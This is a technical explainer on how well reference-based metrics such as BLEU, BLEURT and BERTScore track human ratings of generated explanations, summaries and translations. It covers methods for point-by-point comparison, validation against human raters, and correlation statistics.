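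A reference can also be correct but worse than the candidate. For *ChartQA-X* (Hegde, Fazli and Seifi, 2025), a dataset of explanations for questions about charts, five people each wrote 20 explanations. For other questions, they then chose between a human-written and a model-written explanation without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's in 68 of 100 cases. The sample is small, and the result measures preference, not correctness. They disliked some of the rejected explanations for being far too long.

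In *References Matter* (2025), three graduate students in computational linguistics compared nine summaries of each of 48 documents, four by language models and five by people. They chose each model's summary as the best for 11% to 17% of the documents, and each person's for 9% on average. The models' summaries also typically got higher ratings than the human ones.

A reference-based metric cannot score a candidate higher for being better than its reference. An exact copy of the reference gets about the highest possible score, so any improvement makes the candidate less similar and tends to lower its score. If people prefer the candidates to the references, a low score may mean that the candidate has improved on its reference.

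Better writing doesn't always make a better reference either. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) compared four human translations of the same English news texts into Czech. BLEURT's item-level Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.159 with the weakest translation as the reference, 0.199 with one from a high-quality translation agency, and 0.178 with the best and most expensive one, by academic experts. The experts had restructured many sentences to make them sound natural in Czech, so good machine translations, which stay closer to the English, matched theirs less well. This happened even though the source text fixed the content. An expert's original explanation of erosion might likewise be the best in a dataset but a poor reference for scoring the others.

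### Comparing two explanations point by point

To tell a difference in focus from a real fault, one can compare the two explanations by hand.

1. **Check the reference.** Compare it with the thing it explains, such as the chart, the program or a textbook. Cross out anything false, so that the candidate does not lose credit for leaving it out.
2. **List the points in both texts.** A point is a statement that could be true or false by itself. "Tree roots hold the soil in place, so clearing trees leads to erosion" makes two points. Divide both texts equally finely, or one broad statement may seem to match none of three narrow ones.
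3. **Mark each point** with one of the labels in the table below. Points count as shared if they mean the same thing, whatever their wording.
4. **Decide what the marks mean for the explanation as a whole.**

| Mark | What it means for the candidate |
|---|---|
| Shared | No penalty is due, so any loss comes from wording or structure |
| Extra and true | A different focus, and no fault unless it distracts the reader |
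| Extra and false | An error, however similar the rest is |
| Missing and needed | A gap in the explanation |
| Missing but not needed | A different focus |

Checking whether an extra point is true requires going back to the facts, because the reference doesn't include it. Deciding whether a missing point is needed is harder. By the test in the teachers' definition of an extra detail, the point is needed if leaving it out creates an important gap. That depends on the candidate's own reasoning, since a point essential to the reference may be unnecessary in an explanation with different reasoning.

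Jansen and colleagues give the example of a question about what generates waves that can travel through a vacuum, where the answer is a light bulb. One of the reference's facts, which the teachers rated core, is that light can travel through a vacuum. The schema model's explanation lacks this fact, so the automatic scoring marked it incomplete. But the explanation includes the fact that light travels fastest through a vacuum, which implies that light can travel through one. The human judgement was that it was complete.

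Applied to candidate A from the tree-root example, "Without trees, wind and rain wash the ground away", the procedure gives these marks:

- The loss of trees leads to the loss of soil: shared.
- Wind and rain carry the soil away: extra and true.
- Roots hold the soil in place: missing, but not needed for a reader who only wants to know what happens to the soil.

A has no fault for this reader, so its low score is a penalty for focus and wording. If an exam question asked how trees protect the soil, A would be incomplete without the point about roots. It is therefore best to write down who the explanation is for and what that person needs from it before marking any points. Candidate B fails for any reader because it adds the false claim that "planting trees leads to erosion".

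A second person should mark at least some of the explanations independently. Experienced teachers gave the same rating to only 61% of facts, partly because they disagreed about how much detail an explanation needs. They also said facts were hard to judge in isolation, so markers should see the whole explanation when they mark each point.

If the marks show no fault, you can then measure how much the difference in focus lowered the score. You do this by adding the missing but unneeded points to the candidate, in the reference's words, and scoring it again. Adding "Tree roots hold the soil in place" to candidate A raises its ROUGE-L F1 from 0.091 to 0.483. For a reader who didn't need the point about roots, the explanation has hardly improved, yet its score is about five times as high. Some of this gain comes from using the reference's exact wording, so it helps to test a paraphrase of the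 added point too.

A similar test for metrics that measure precision is to remove extra but true points. If removing a correct and helpful detail raises the score, the metric was penalising that detail.

### What more references can do

The usual way to avoid penalizing a different but valid focus is to collect several references for each item and keep the highest score. Gupta and colleagues tested this by collecting four more replies for each of 6,740 points in a set of conversations, asking the writers to make them diverse. In one conversation, a restaurant customer asks for the bill and the model replies, "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you." People gave this reply the top rating, 5. Its BLEU-2 score was 0.028 with only the original reference, "ok, how was everything?", and 0.326 with all five references, which included "i'll be right back with it".

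The new references also improved the metrics' agreement with human ratings of 500 replies, as these item-level Spearman correlations show.

| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.025 | 0.208 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.072 | 0.220 |
| METEOR | 0.106 | 0.225 |

BLEU-2 scored human replies below those of three of the four models when it used one reference, but well above all four when it used several. This is consistent with the single reference having penalised people for choosing more varied content. However, the gains from adding references levelled off at around four to eight, and a correlation of about 0.2 is still too weak for judging a single reply.

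Extra references help less in translation, because the source text already fixes the content. Zouhar and Bojar found that the average Kendall correlation of six metrics rose from 0.154 with the best single reference to 0.166 with all four. Gains beyond about seven references were negligible. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, found that extra references didn't improve BLEU's agreement with people on high-quality translations, but having linguists paraphrase the existing references did. Paraphrases add new wording, which is the main way good translations differ. They would not help an explanation that makes a different point, so extra references for explanations should come from people who have not seen the first one.

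For summaries, adding references helped metrics score older systems but not newer language models. *References Matter* used up to 11 references per news article to score 16 systems from 2017 to 2019, and the metrics' item-level agreement with human ratings rose as references were added. BLEURT was worse than ROUGE with a single reference but overtook the word-overlap metrics with more. For the four newer language models, which were scored with up to five references, adding references made no difference or slightly reduced agreement, possibly because these models' summaries were about as good as the references, so greater similarity no longer meant higher quality. The ratings were also nearly all high, which left little variation for a metric to predict.

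The longer a text is, the harder it is to cover its valid versions with references. *SQuALITY* (2022) is a dataset of questions about science fiction stories in which four different writers answered each question. The answers average 237 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph. Two answers to the same question share 33% of their words and 9% of their two-word sequences, compared with 20% and 3% for answers about different stories.

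One question is about what the CPA, a crime prevention agency, is and does. All the writers describe its surveillance, but one also mentions children's clubs that keep records on criminals, another mentions rewards for reporting crimes, and a third mentions identity cards that show a person's tendency to commit crimes. These details are all correct, but a reader doesn't need any of them.

Using four references instead of fewer hardly changed the metrics' agreement with human ratings on SQuALITY. For the better of two models, the average score over the four references was 37.9 on ROUGE-1 and 84.8 on BERTScore, and the highest was 41.5 and 85.5, respectively. All four references were about equally far from the model's answer, so choosing the closest one made little difference.

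The number of possible explanations grows much faster than anyone can write references. On average, a WorldTree question has about six facts in its reference and 18 other relevant ones. There are 134,596 ways to choose six facts from these 24. Most of these sets are probably not complete explanations, but even if only one in a thousand were, the question would have about 135 valid ones. Researchers have collected several references per question for explanations of two or three facts, but Jansen and colleagues doubt that this would work for longer ones.

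Keeping the highest score also fails when a candidate combines points from different references. Suppose one reference explains erosion by roots and another by rain, and a candidate covers both. Each comparison then gives credit for only half of the candidate. The point-by-point procedure avoids this if one first merges the points of all the references into a single list, because each of the candidate's points then needs to match only one entry. Even three or four explanations by different people can make this list much more complete, though a true point that they all missed still needs checking against the facts.

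## Comparing scores with human ratings of explanations

Researchers can learn directly what low scores mean for a set of explanations by having people rate the same explanations and checking whether the ratings correlate with the scores, but they often skip this step. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from November 2026, treats BLEU and BERTScore results as a sign of how plausible users would find its generated explanations. A few studies have tested whether people's ratings of explanations correlate with such scores, and most found a weak relationship.

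### Human explanations of three diagrams

Clinciu and colleagues tested eleven metrics on the explanations that volunteers had written for three Bayesian networks. The networks modeled what sets off a burglar alarm, what makes the grass wet and what determines whether a product sells. Each explanation had at least three ratings, and those with top ratings for both informativeness and clarity served as references. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the metrics' scores and the median ratings.

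| Metric | Informativeness | Clarity | Informativeness, by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.25, 0.38, 0.58 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.37, 0.21, 0.52 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27, 0.25, 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.29, 0.28, 0.34 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02, 0.21, 0.13 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.11, −0.04, 0.16 |

If scores and ratings both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that BLEURT puts about 63% of pairs of explanations in the same order as people do. The figure for BLEU-4 would be 54%, and guessing gives 50%.

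BLEURT and BERTScore correlated best with the human ratings, but the size of their lead is uncertain. With the collection's 142 rated explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from 0.24 to 0.52 for BLEURT and from 0.15 to 0.45 for BLEU-1. The real intervals may be wider, because the tests may have used fewer explanations. The paper doesn't mark a correlation of 0.23 as statistically significant, although a correlation of that size normally would be with 142 texts.

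The choice of texts probably made the metrics look better than they would in practice. Clinciu and colleagues counted ratings of 5 or more as good and lower ones as bad, and they dropped an explanation if its numbers of good and bad ratings differed by no more than one. With three raters, this rule keeps only the explanations that all three rated good or all three rated bad, so it removed many of the hardest cases. The references were also explanations that people were known to like, which most datasets don't have.

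With a correlation of 0.39, BLEURT can still give similar scores to explanations that people rated very differently. "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" had a median of 7 on both scales and a BLEURT score of 0.52. The explanation of how subsidies and harvests affect a price scored slightly higher, at 0.56, despite medians of 6 for informativeness and 2.5 for clarity. Those two had different references, so a fairer comparison is between two explanations of the wet grass. Both had 7 for informativeness and a BLEURT score of 0.65, but one had 7 for clarity and the other 3. BLEURT did better at the bottom of the scale, where it gave 0.00 to "Sensors = Alarm = prevention or ALERT", which had a median of 1 on both scales. Much of the agreement between BLEURT and the human ratings may come from fragments like this one, which are easy to recognize as bad without a metric.

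### Models with different scores and similar ratings

Schuff and colleagues cited the advantage Clinciu and colleagues had found for BLEURT and asked whether BLEURT could replace a user study. They used e-SNLI, a dataset of labelled sentence pairs with human explanations. Their eleven models had average BLEURT scores from −0.871 to −0.511. Crowdworkers then judged seven of the models and the human references on 100 test items. Five people judged each item, which gave 500 ratings per model on each of four questions: whether the label was right, and whether the explanation was correct, was grammatical and included the common knowledge it needed.

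| Rated model | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| WT5-11B, a large Google model | 29.01 | −0.511 |
| Ensemble, with GPT-2 writing the explanations | 27.09 | −0.577 |
| GPT-2 alone | 26.90 | −0.577 |
| Basic model with word relations | 20.10 | −0.799 |
| Basic model | 19.71 | −0.820 |
| Basic model with word relations and background phrases | 19.66 | −0.809 |
| Basic model with background phrases | 18.84 | −0.822 |

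The largest gaps in this table are 10.17 points of BLEU and 0.31 of BLEURT, both between the first and last rows. The human ratings for those two rows did not differ significantly on any of the four questions. The human references ranked in the lower half on all four.

Two other pairs of models did differ significantly on explanation correctness: the ensemble and the basic model, and the ensemble and the version with both additions. Both differences apparently favoured the ensemble, which is consistent with the BLEU and BLEURT scores. GPT-2 alone did not differ significantly from either of the other two models, though it generates the ensemble's explanations and has almost the same scores as the ensemble. Results this close to the significance threshold are weak evidence that one pair of models differs and another doesn't.

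If about three-quarters of the answers were "yes" and the 500 ratings per model were independent, two models would have to differ by roughly 8 percentage points to count as significantly different, after correcting for the 28 pairwise comparisons among the eight sets of explanations. Smaller differences could easily have gone unnoticed, so the study doesn't prove that people found the models equally good. It does show that a gain of 10 BLEU points, which most readers would consider large, can come with no improvement that 500 ratings per model can detect.

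### How both results can hold

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) says that Schuff and colleagues, unlike Clinciu and colleagues, found no apparent correlation between metrics and human ratings. But Clinciu and colleagues looked at agreement on individual items, while Schuff and colleagues compared whole systems by their averages.

When BLEURT scores correlate only weakly with ratings of individual explanations, the expected differences in ratings between systems are small. If the best and worst models' average BLEURT scores were half a standard deviation apart (an invented figure), a correlation of 0.39 would give an expected gap in ratings of about 0.39 × 0.5, or 0.2 standard deviations. For yes-or-no ratings that are "yes" three-quarters of the time, one standard deviation is 0.43, so the expected gap is about 8 percentage points, which is at the limit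 of what the e-SNLI study could detect. The same item-level correlation could therefore have produced both studies' results.

The spread of quality matters too. Clinciu and colleagues' collection ranged from meaningless fragments to explanations with perfect ratings, and a wide range makes any correlation easier to see. If the scores in a new collection vary only half as much and the relationship is otherwise the same, a correlation of 0.39 shrinks to about 0.21:

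new correlation = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the old correlation and u is the new spread divided by the old spread. Comparing models by their averages narrows the range further, because every model writes both good and bad explanations.

Disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation. Clinciu and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.377 for informativeness and 0.319 for clarity, and for the wet-grass network only 0.202 and 0.182, even after the contested explanations had gone. If alpha is taken as the reliability of one rating, averaging k ratings gives a reliability of

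k × alpha ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

With three ratings and an alpha of 0.377, the reliability of the average rating is about 0.64. Noise of this kind multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the reliability, here 0.80, so BLEURT's correlation of 0.39 would rise to about 0.49 without this noise. Unreliable ratings therefore explain some of the weak agreement between BLEURT and the human raters, but not most of it.

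Another possible cause in the e-SNLI study is that the human references received low ratings, so an explanation that resembles them more closely is not necessarily better.

### When explanations have more room to differ

The largest early test, *e-ViL* (2021), compares ten metrics with human ratings of 3,566 explanations about images. Four models generated the explanations for three datasets. In VQA-X, the models explain an answer to a question about a photo. In e-SNLI-VE, they explain whether a photo supports a statement. The VCR questions are about film stills and require guesses about people's motives and what will happen next. Raters judged whether each explanation justified the answer, and the researchers calculated item-level Spearman correlations between the metric scores and the ratings.

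| Metric | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 | 0.293 |
| METEOR | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.288 |
| BLEURT | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 | 0.248 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 | 0.238 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 | 0.216 |

The order of the metrics changes from one dataset to the next, and METEOR, which was nearly useless for informativeness in Clinciu and colleagues' study, is close to the top here. Agreement with human ratings varies much more between datasets than between metrics. On VQA-X, many explanations are obvious from the answer, such as that a woman is surfing because she is riding a wave on a surfboard. There are few other sensible things to say, so a good explanation tends to resemble the reference. On VCR, explanations are more speculative and there are more ways to explain the same thing, which the researchers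 suggest is why agreement is lowest there. When choosing a published correlation to rely on, it is therefore more important that its task allows a similar range of explanations than which metric did best.

The correlations for all three datasets together are higher than those for two of the datasets alone. Pooling can raise a correlation when one dataset has both higher scores and higher ratings than the others, so it is best to calculate correlations within each dataset first.

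How well metric scores agree with human ratings also depends on what people rate. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) used ECQA, a dataset of common-sense questions with human-written explanations. Three crowdworkers rated explanations from 1 to 3 on several criteria, including grammar, sufficiency (whether the explanation gives an adequate reason for the answer) and conciseness. Explanations that scored high on BLEU and BERTScore also tended to get good grammar ratings. For sufficiency and conciseness, individual explanations often had a low metric score but a good human rating, more so with BLEU than with BERTScore.

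The averages for whole systems look rather different. Most systems in the table take explanations from OPT-13B, a language model from Meta, and filter, rewrite or cut them.

| System | BLEU-4 | BERTScore | Sufficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on ECQA | 11.22 | 87.67 | 2.40 | 1.84 |
| OPT, filtered and rewritten | 3.19 | 85.86 | 2.35 | 2.56 |
| OPT, filtered | 3.39 | 85.35 | 2.30 | 1.77 |
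| OPT, rewritten | 2.78 | 85.02 | 2.17 | 2.59 |
| OPT | 3.15 | 84.38 | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| OPT, cut to extracts | 3.78 | 84.75 | 1.57 | 1.75 |

BERTScore ranks the six systems in almost the same order as the human ratings for sufficiency, with a Kendall's coefficient of 0.87, but agrees less with the ratings for conciseness (0.47). BLEU-4 reaches only 0.20 for sufficiency and −0.20 for conciseness. It gives its second-highest score to the extracts, which had the worst ratings for sufficiency, and its score for OPT's explanations falls when rewriting makes them much more concise. The comparison covers only six systems, and people rated only a sample of the items used to compute the scores. BERTScore could still have helped to choose a system here, although it was a bad guide to whether any one explanation was sufficient.

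*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) uses a harder test than ratings by measuring whether explanations help lay people answer questions. Similarity to a human explanation was not a good indicator of how useful an explanation was. Concise explanations and those that added something new tended to be more useful.

### Scores that become targets

A metric that once agreed with human ratings may stop agreeing once researchers try to raise it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, looked for this effect in HotpotQA, a public ranking of systems that answer questions from Wikipedia and explain each answer by selecting the sentences that support it. The ranking uses joint-F1, which combines how much the answer and the selected sentences each overlap with a human-made reference. Joint-F1 shares the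 assumption of text-similarity metrics that a better explanation is closer to the reference, although it isn't a text-similarity metric itself.

Seventy-five crowdworkers rated the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. Schuff and colleagues then calculated how well joint-F1 agreed with the ratings of systems submitted within a twelve-month window, which they moved forward through the ranking's history. The correlations fell from moderate to low, and some became negative. Each window held few systems because there were only ten submissions in all. Later systems may also have been closer to one another in quality, which would lower the correlations without any Goodhart effect. The crowdworkers also rated seven of the submitted systems as more usable than the reference answers and sentences, so systems at the top of this ranking had little to gain from getting closer to the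 reference.

Using BLEURT to train a model, or to pick the best of several versions, carries the same risk. The metric's agreement with people on the old explanations is weak evidence that it will agree with them on the new ones, because training and selection both favour whatever raises the score, including wording that doesn't help a reader.

### Explanations by newer models

The models in these studies date from 2022 or earlier, and several are versions of GPT-2, which often wrote nonsense. Nonsense is the easiest kind of explanation for a metric to score correctly, and current models rarely produce it. Recent evidence doesn't show better agreement between metrics and human ratings.

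In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had medical experts write step-by-step reasoning for 500 difficult questions. The experts also graded explanations generated by twelve models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, by the share of the necessary reasoning steps each explanation contained. The item-level Pearson correlations between these grades and BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BLEURT and BERTScore ranged from −0.17 to 0.45, depending on the metric and the model.

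BERTScore also failed to rank the models as the experts did. Its highest average, 0.630, went to Med42-70B, which had the lowest expert grade, 0.453. BLEURT's highest average went to MedGemma-27B, which had the highest expert grade, 0.759, but its lowest went to o3, which answered the most questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues used the metrics' default settings and did not name the BLEURT checkpoint, so another checkpoint might have done better.

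The experts checked whether each explanation contained the steps of the written reasoning, so their grades already rewarded making the same points as the reference. A metric that could detect those points in different wording should have agreed well with the experts, which makes these results worse for the metrics than they first appear. An LLM judge given the same list of steps reached correlations of 0.68 to 0.87, partly because it was doing the same task as the experts. A correct explanation that reaches the diagnosis by another route could get lower scores from the experts, the judge and BLEURT.

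Cho and Choi (2025), in *Evaluating Causal Explanation in Medical Reports with LLM-Based and Human-Aligned Metrics*, studied reports that explain how medical findings lead to a diagnosis. In one task, three systems had to justify a doctor's multiple-choice answers. The system with the lowest BERTScore (0.099) had the highest expert rating (0.816), while the system with the highest BERTScore (0.224) was rated 0.783. In the other task, based on chest X-ray findings, BERTScore ranged from 0.179 to 0.281 across five systems, while expert ratings ranged only from 0.682 to 0.694. Those ratings are too close to support any ranking, and the study had few reviewers and no measure of their agreement. The study shows that a well-received explanation system can get a low score, but it is too small to show how common such cases are.

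Studies of software also found problems with similarity metrics. For generated code reviews, which tell a programmer what is wrong with a change, *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation with human scores of 0.22 for BLEU and up to 0.38 for whole-text embeddings. *From Issues to Insights* (2026) describes a system that explains software using records kept by the software's developers. The team that built the system abandoned BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore because these metrics often penalised valid paraphrases and missed factual errors such as "50MB" for "500MB", but it published no correlations.

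### Rating your own explanations

A published correlation is a weak substitute for a test on one's own material. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) points out that validation studies use different tasks, correlation measures and significance tests, and that their human ratings vary in quality. A test on one or two hundred explanations is often feasible and can be modeled on the studies above.

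To choose explanations for human rating, researchers can sort them by score, divide them into five equally large groups and draw the same number at random from each. This covers the whole range without overrepresenting extreme scores, which would inflate the correlation. If there are several systems, the sample should use the same questions for all of them. It should exclude any text that also serves as a reference, because that text would match itself perfectly. Researchers who want to study more low-scored explanations can draw extra ones but should leave them out of the correlation.

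The next step is to collect separate ratings of correctness and usefulness. People with the right knowledge should judge correctness, with the material being explained in front of them. The intended readers should judge usefulness, since a finding about experts may not hold for schoolchildren. The two sets of ratings should ideally come from different people, because someone who likes an explanation may rate it higher on both. In Clinciu and colleagues' study, informativeness and clarity had a correlation of 0.82, and it is hard to know how much of that reflects a real relationship between the two qualities.

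Raters shouldn't see the scores or know which system wrote a text. The procedure in *e-ViL* is a good model:

- The raters first answer the question themselves, and the researchers discard the ratings of anyone who gets it wrong.
- Three people rate each explanation, choosing from "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no", which count as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.
- The human reference appears next to the generated explanation without a label, so the raters judge both by the same standard and nobody knows which is which.
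- The raters also mark the main fault, such as a false description or a reason that doesn't justify the answer.

Ratings of the unlabelled reference also show how good the references are. In *e-ViL*, raters gave "no" or "weak no" to between 9% and 17% of the references, depending on the dataset. If the reference is presented as the right answer, people may end up rating similarity to it. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal solutions, word-overlap metrics correlated at about 0.7 with human grades, but the graders used a rubric based on the reference.

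If the explanations are supposed to help people do something, the evaluation should measure that as well. Schuff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rated one decision aid as more helpful and trustworthy but performed better with another. A simple test is to give some readers the explanation and others none, and compare how many in each group can answer a related question.

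The main drawback of human ratings is the expert time they take. Zhou and colleagues' experts took about 3,700 minutes on average, or about seven and a half minutes per explanation if that figure covers one model's 500 answers. At that rate, two experts rating 100 explanations each would need about 25 hours in total.

It helps to report Krippendorff's alpha for each question before removing anything. A low alpha limits how high any correlation can be, and it may also mean that the instructions are unclear or that readers have different needs. Explanations on which people disagree are worth keeping, because a metric will have to score such texts in practice.

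Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient between the scores and the average ratings, calculated separately for correctness and usefulness within each system and dataset, measures item-level agreement. Bootstrapping adds a confidence interval. It draws as many questions as the sample contains, at random and with repeats allowed, recalculates the coefficient, and repeats this a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Each question is drawn with all its explanations because they share a reference. With 50 explanations, an observed correlation of 0.39 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.60. With 200, the range is about 0.27 to 0.50.

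Length can create agreement that has nothing to do with similarity. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations got better ratings from people, with a Spearman correlation of 0.458. If longer texts also get higher scores, as they often do with ROUGE-L, part of the agreement comes from length alone. A partial correlation removes that part:

partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) ÷ √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

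r₁ is the correlation between score and rating, r₂ between score and length, and r₃ between rating and length. If r₁ is 0.39, r₂ is 0.5 (an invented figure) and r₃ is 0.458, the partial correlation between score and rating, controlling for length, is only 0.21.

Agreement between a metric and people on how to rank systems is weak evidence when there are few systems. A metric that scores three systems at random has a one in six chance of ranking them exactly as people do, and with five systems the chance is 1 in 120. With only two or three systems, it is better to report the difference in their average human ratings, with a confidence interval, alongside the difference in their metric scores. The statistical model that Schuff and colleagues used for e-SNLI is useful for this because it accounts for generous raters and easy questions. The whole test needs repeating when the explanations come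 from a new model or from one tuned to score higher on the metric.

The last step is to read the low-scored explanations that people approved. A correlation measures how closely scores and ratings move together, but someone deciding what to do with low-scored explanations needs to know how many of them are good. In this example, which uses invented counts, people rated 120 explanations and approved those they judged both correct and useful.

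| BLEURT score | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 24 | 16 |
| Middle third | 29 | 11 |
| Highest third | 33 | 7 |

The scores do follow the ratings here, since the share of approved explanations rises from 60% in the lowest-scoring third to 83% in the highest. But discarding the lowest third would remove 24 explanations that people approved, along with only 16 of the 34 that they rejected. Applying the rewording test and the point-by-point comparison to the 24 would show how many scored low because of wording, structure, focus or an error in the reference. If most of them make valid points that the reference lacks, a second reference by another person will help more than a different metric. The seven rejected explanations with high scores are also worth reading, because they are likely to include false near-copies of the reference.

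## How well scores follow human ratings in other text-generation tasks

Scialom and Hill (2021), in *BEAMetrics*, criticise researchers for applying a metric that works on one task to another without considering its limits. BERTScore, for example, spread from translation to summarisation, where its scores agree only weakly with human ratings. Choosing a metric for explanations because it did well on another task carries the same risk. Whether a good result carries over depends mainly on how tightly the input determined the correct output in the original test. It also depends on what the raters judged, how much the texts differed in quality, and whether the result concerns single texts or averages.

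### Translation

The input determines the output more closely in translation than in other text-generation tasks, and BLEURT's best-known results are for translation. Sellam and colleagues compared metrics on news sentences translated into English for the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019. The table gives each metric's item-level Kendall correlation with human ratings, averaged over seven source languages and multiplied by 100.

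| Metric | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence BLEU | 32.4 | 22.8 | 22.7 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 58.0 | 32.9 | 32.0 |
| BLEURT | 62.5 | 35.6 | 33.8 |

In 2017, BLEURT's correlation of 62.5 meant that it put about 81% of pairs in the same order as the raters did, compared with 79% for BERTScore and 66% for sentence BLEU. In 2019, BLEURT's figure was only 67%, about the same as BLEU's in 2017. Its lead over BERTScore in correlation also fell from 4.5 points to 1.8, and the two metrics tied on the contest's own measure for 2019.

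BLEURT's correlation with human ratings dropped after 2017 partly because the ratings became less reliable. BLEURT itself had not become worse, and it had far more training data by 2019. The organisers of the 2017 contest collected 15 ratings for each translation, so a second round of rating would have given almost the same results. The ratings for the next two years were noisier, which lowers the correlation for every metric. A difference in correlation between two datasets may therefore reflect the quality of the ratings more than the quality of the metric.

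In Sellam and colleagues' tests with skewed data, every metric's agreement with human ratings fell as the test set contained more highly rated translations. Telling a good translation from a bad one is easier than ranking two good ones.

On the 2017 translation data, BLEURT had a Pearson correlation of 0.818 with the human ratings, and sentence BLEU had 0.475. By the formula for range restriction, these correlations would have been about 0.58 and 0.26 if the translations had varied only half as much in quality and nothing else had changed.

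People also find close comparisons hard. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. Translation experts then revised the scores and averaged them into a gold standard. When two translations were compared, an annotator's scores favored the same one as the gold standard in only 54.7% of cases on average, even though the gold standard was based on the annotators' scores.

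### The 2025 and 2026 contests

BLEURT no longer appears in the WMT results. It was not among the 48 systems in the 2025 contest for translation metrics, or among the eleven that *Hy-MT3* lists for 2026. *Hy-MT3* copies the results for ten of those eleven from the official findings. The metric most similar to BLEURT in both lists is COMET-22.

| Metric | 2025, passages | 2025, systems | 2026, passages | 2026, systems |
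|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| CometKiwi, no reference | 0.484 | 0.526 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The language model is GPT-4.1 for 2025 and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 2026, and both graded without a reference. The columns for passages use different measures in the two years, so only the order of the metrics is comparable. For single passages, GPT-4.1 was well behind BERTScore in 2025, but Gemini 3.6 Flash was far ahead of it in 2026, and COMET-22 also overtook BERTScore. So a ranking of metrics can change within a year, even on the same task.

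The 2025 figures for single passages also overstate how well metrics follow human ratings. They measure how often a metric and a human rater agree on which of two translations of a passage is better, or agree that the two are equal. To check whether the test was too easy, Lavie and colleagues included a metric that uses only the translation, without the source or the reference. It scored 0.494, slightly more than GPT-4.1 and only 0.06 less than BERTScore. Another check metric used only the source, so it gave all translations of a passage the same score. Its result of 0.193 implies that raters scored about 19% of pairs as equal. Randomly picking the better translation in every pair would therefore match the raters about 40% of the time.

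Even in translation, similarity to a human reference has become a less reliable sign of quality as translations have improved. The title of *REBEAL* (2026) states that human references "are no longer the best translation" and that metrics do not detect this.

### Descriptions of data, summaries, captions and answers

WebNLG, a 2017 contest in turning data into text, restricts the output almost as much as translation does. Each input is one to five facts about something such as a building or an artist, and the output should express only those facts. Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT on 4,677 pairs of texts from the contest, with separate ratings for meaning, grammar and fluency. Without training on these ratings, BLEURT's scores correlated with them about as well as BERTScore's did. A version previously trained on the altered Wikipedia sentences but not on translation ratings became competitive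 after training on 836 rated pairs. So BLEURT can adapt to a new task from a fairly small set of ratings, at least when the input determines what the text should contain.

BEAMetrics combines human ratings from eleven datasets, so researchers can compare the same metrics on very different tasks. The table shows the metrics' item-level Pearson correlations with ratings of correctness, multiplied by 100, using all available references. The tasks that allow the most freedom in the output are at the bottom.

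| Task and dataset | Texts | BLEURT | BERTScore F1 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text: WebNLG | 2,007 | 68.4 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| Simplification: ASSET | 162 | 79.9 | 73.4 | 61.8 |
| Simplification: MUSS | 150 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| Summarisation: MultiSummEval | 2,160 | 46.3 | 62.8 | 50.7 |
| Summarisation: REALSumm | 2,500 | 34.1 | 39.3 | 47.4 |
| Summarisation: SummEval | 1,600 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 16.7 |
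| Captioning: PASCAL-50S | 4,000 | 57.3 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| Captioning: Flickr8k | 5,664 | 60.6 | 47.4 | 48.7 |
| Question answering: EfficientQA | 9,000 | 22.6 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Questions about images: OK-VQA | 300 | 18.4 | 9.9 | 19.3 |

On the eleventh dataset, from WMT 2019, BLEURT has a correlation of 22.8. This figure is not comparable with the others because it comes from judgements of which translation is better, not from ratings on a scale.

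BLEURT beats ROUGE-1 on only four of these ten datasets. Its average correlation with human ratings over all eleven is 41.6, compared with 41.4 for METEOR, 41.2 for ROUGE-1, 39.2 for BERTScore and 34.8 for BLEU. The paper's own averages are much lower, but they also put BLEURT only just ahead of METEOR and ROUGE-1. BLEURT's advantage in translation therefore largely disappears over a wider range of tasks.

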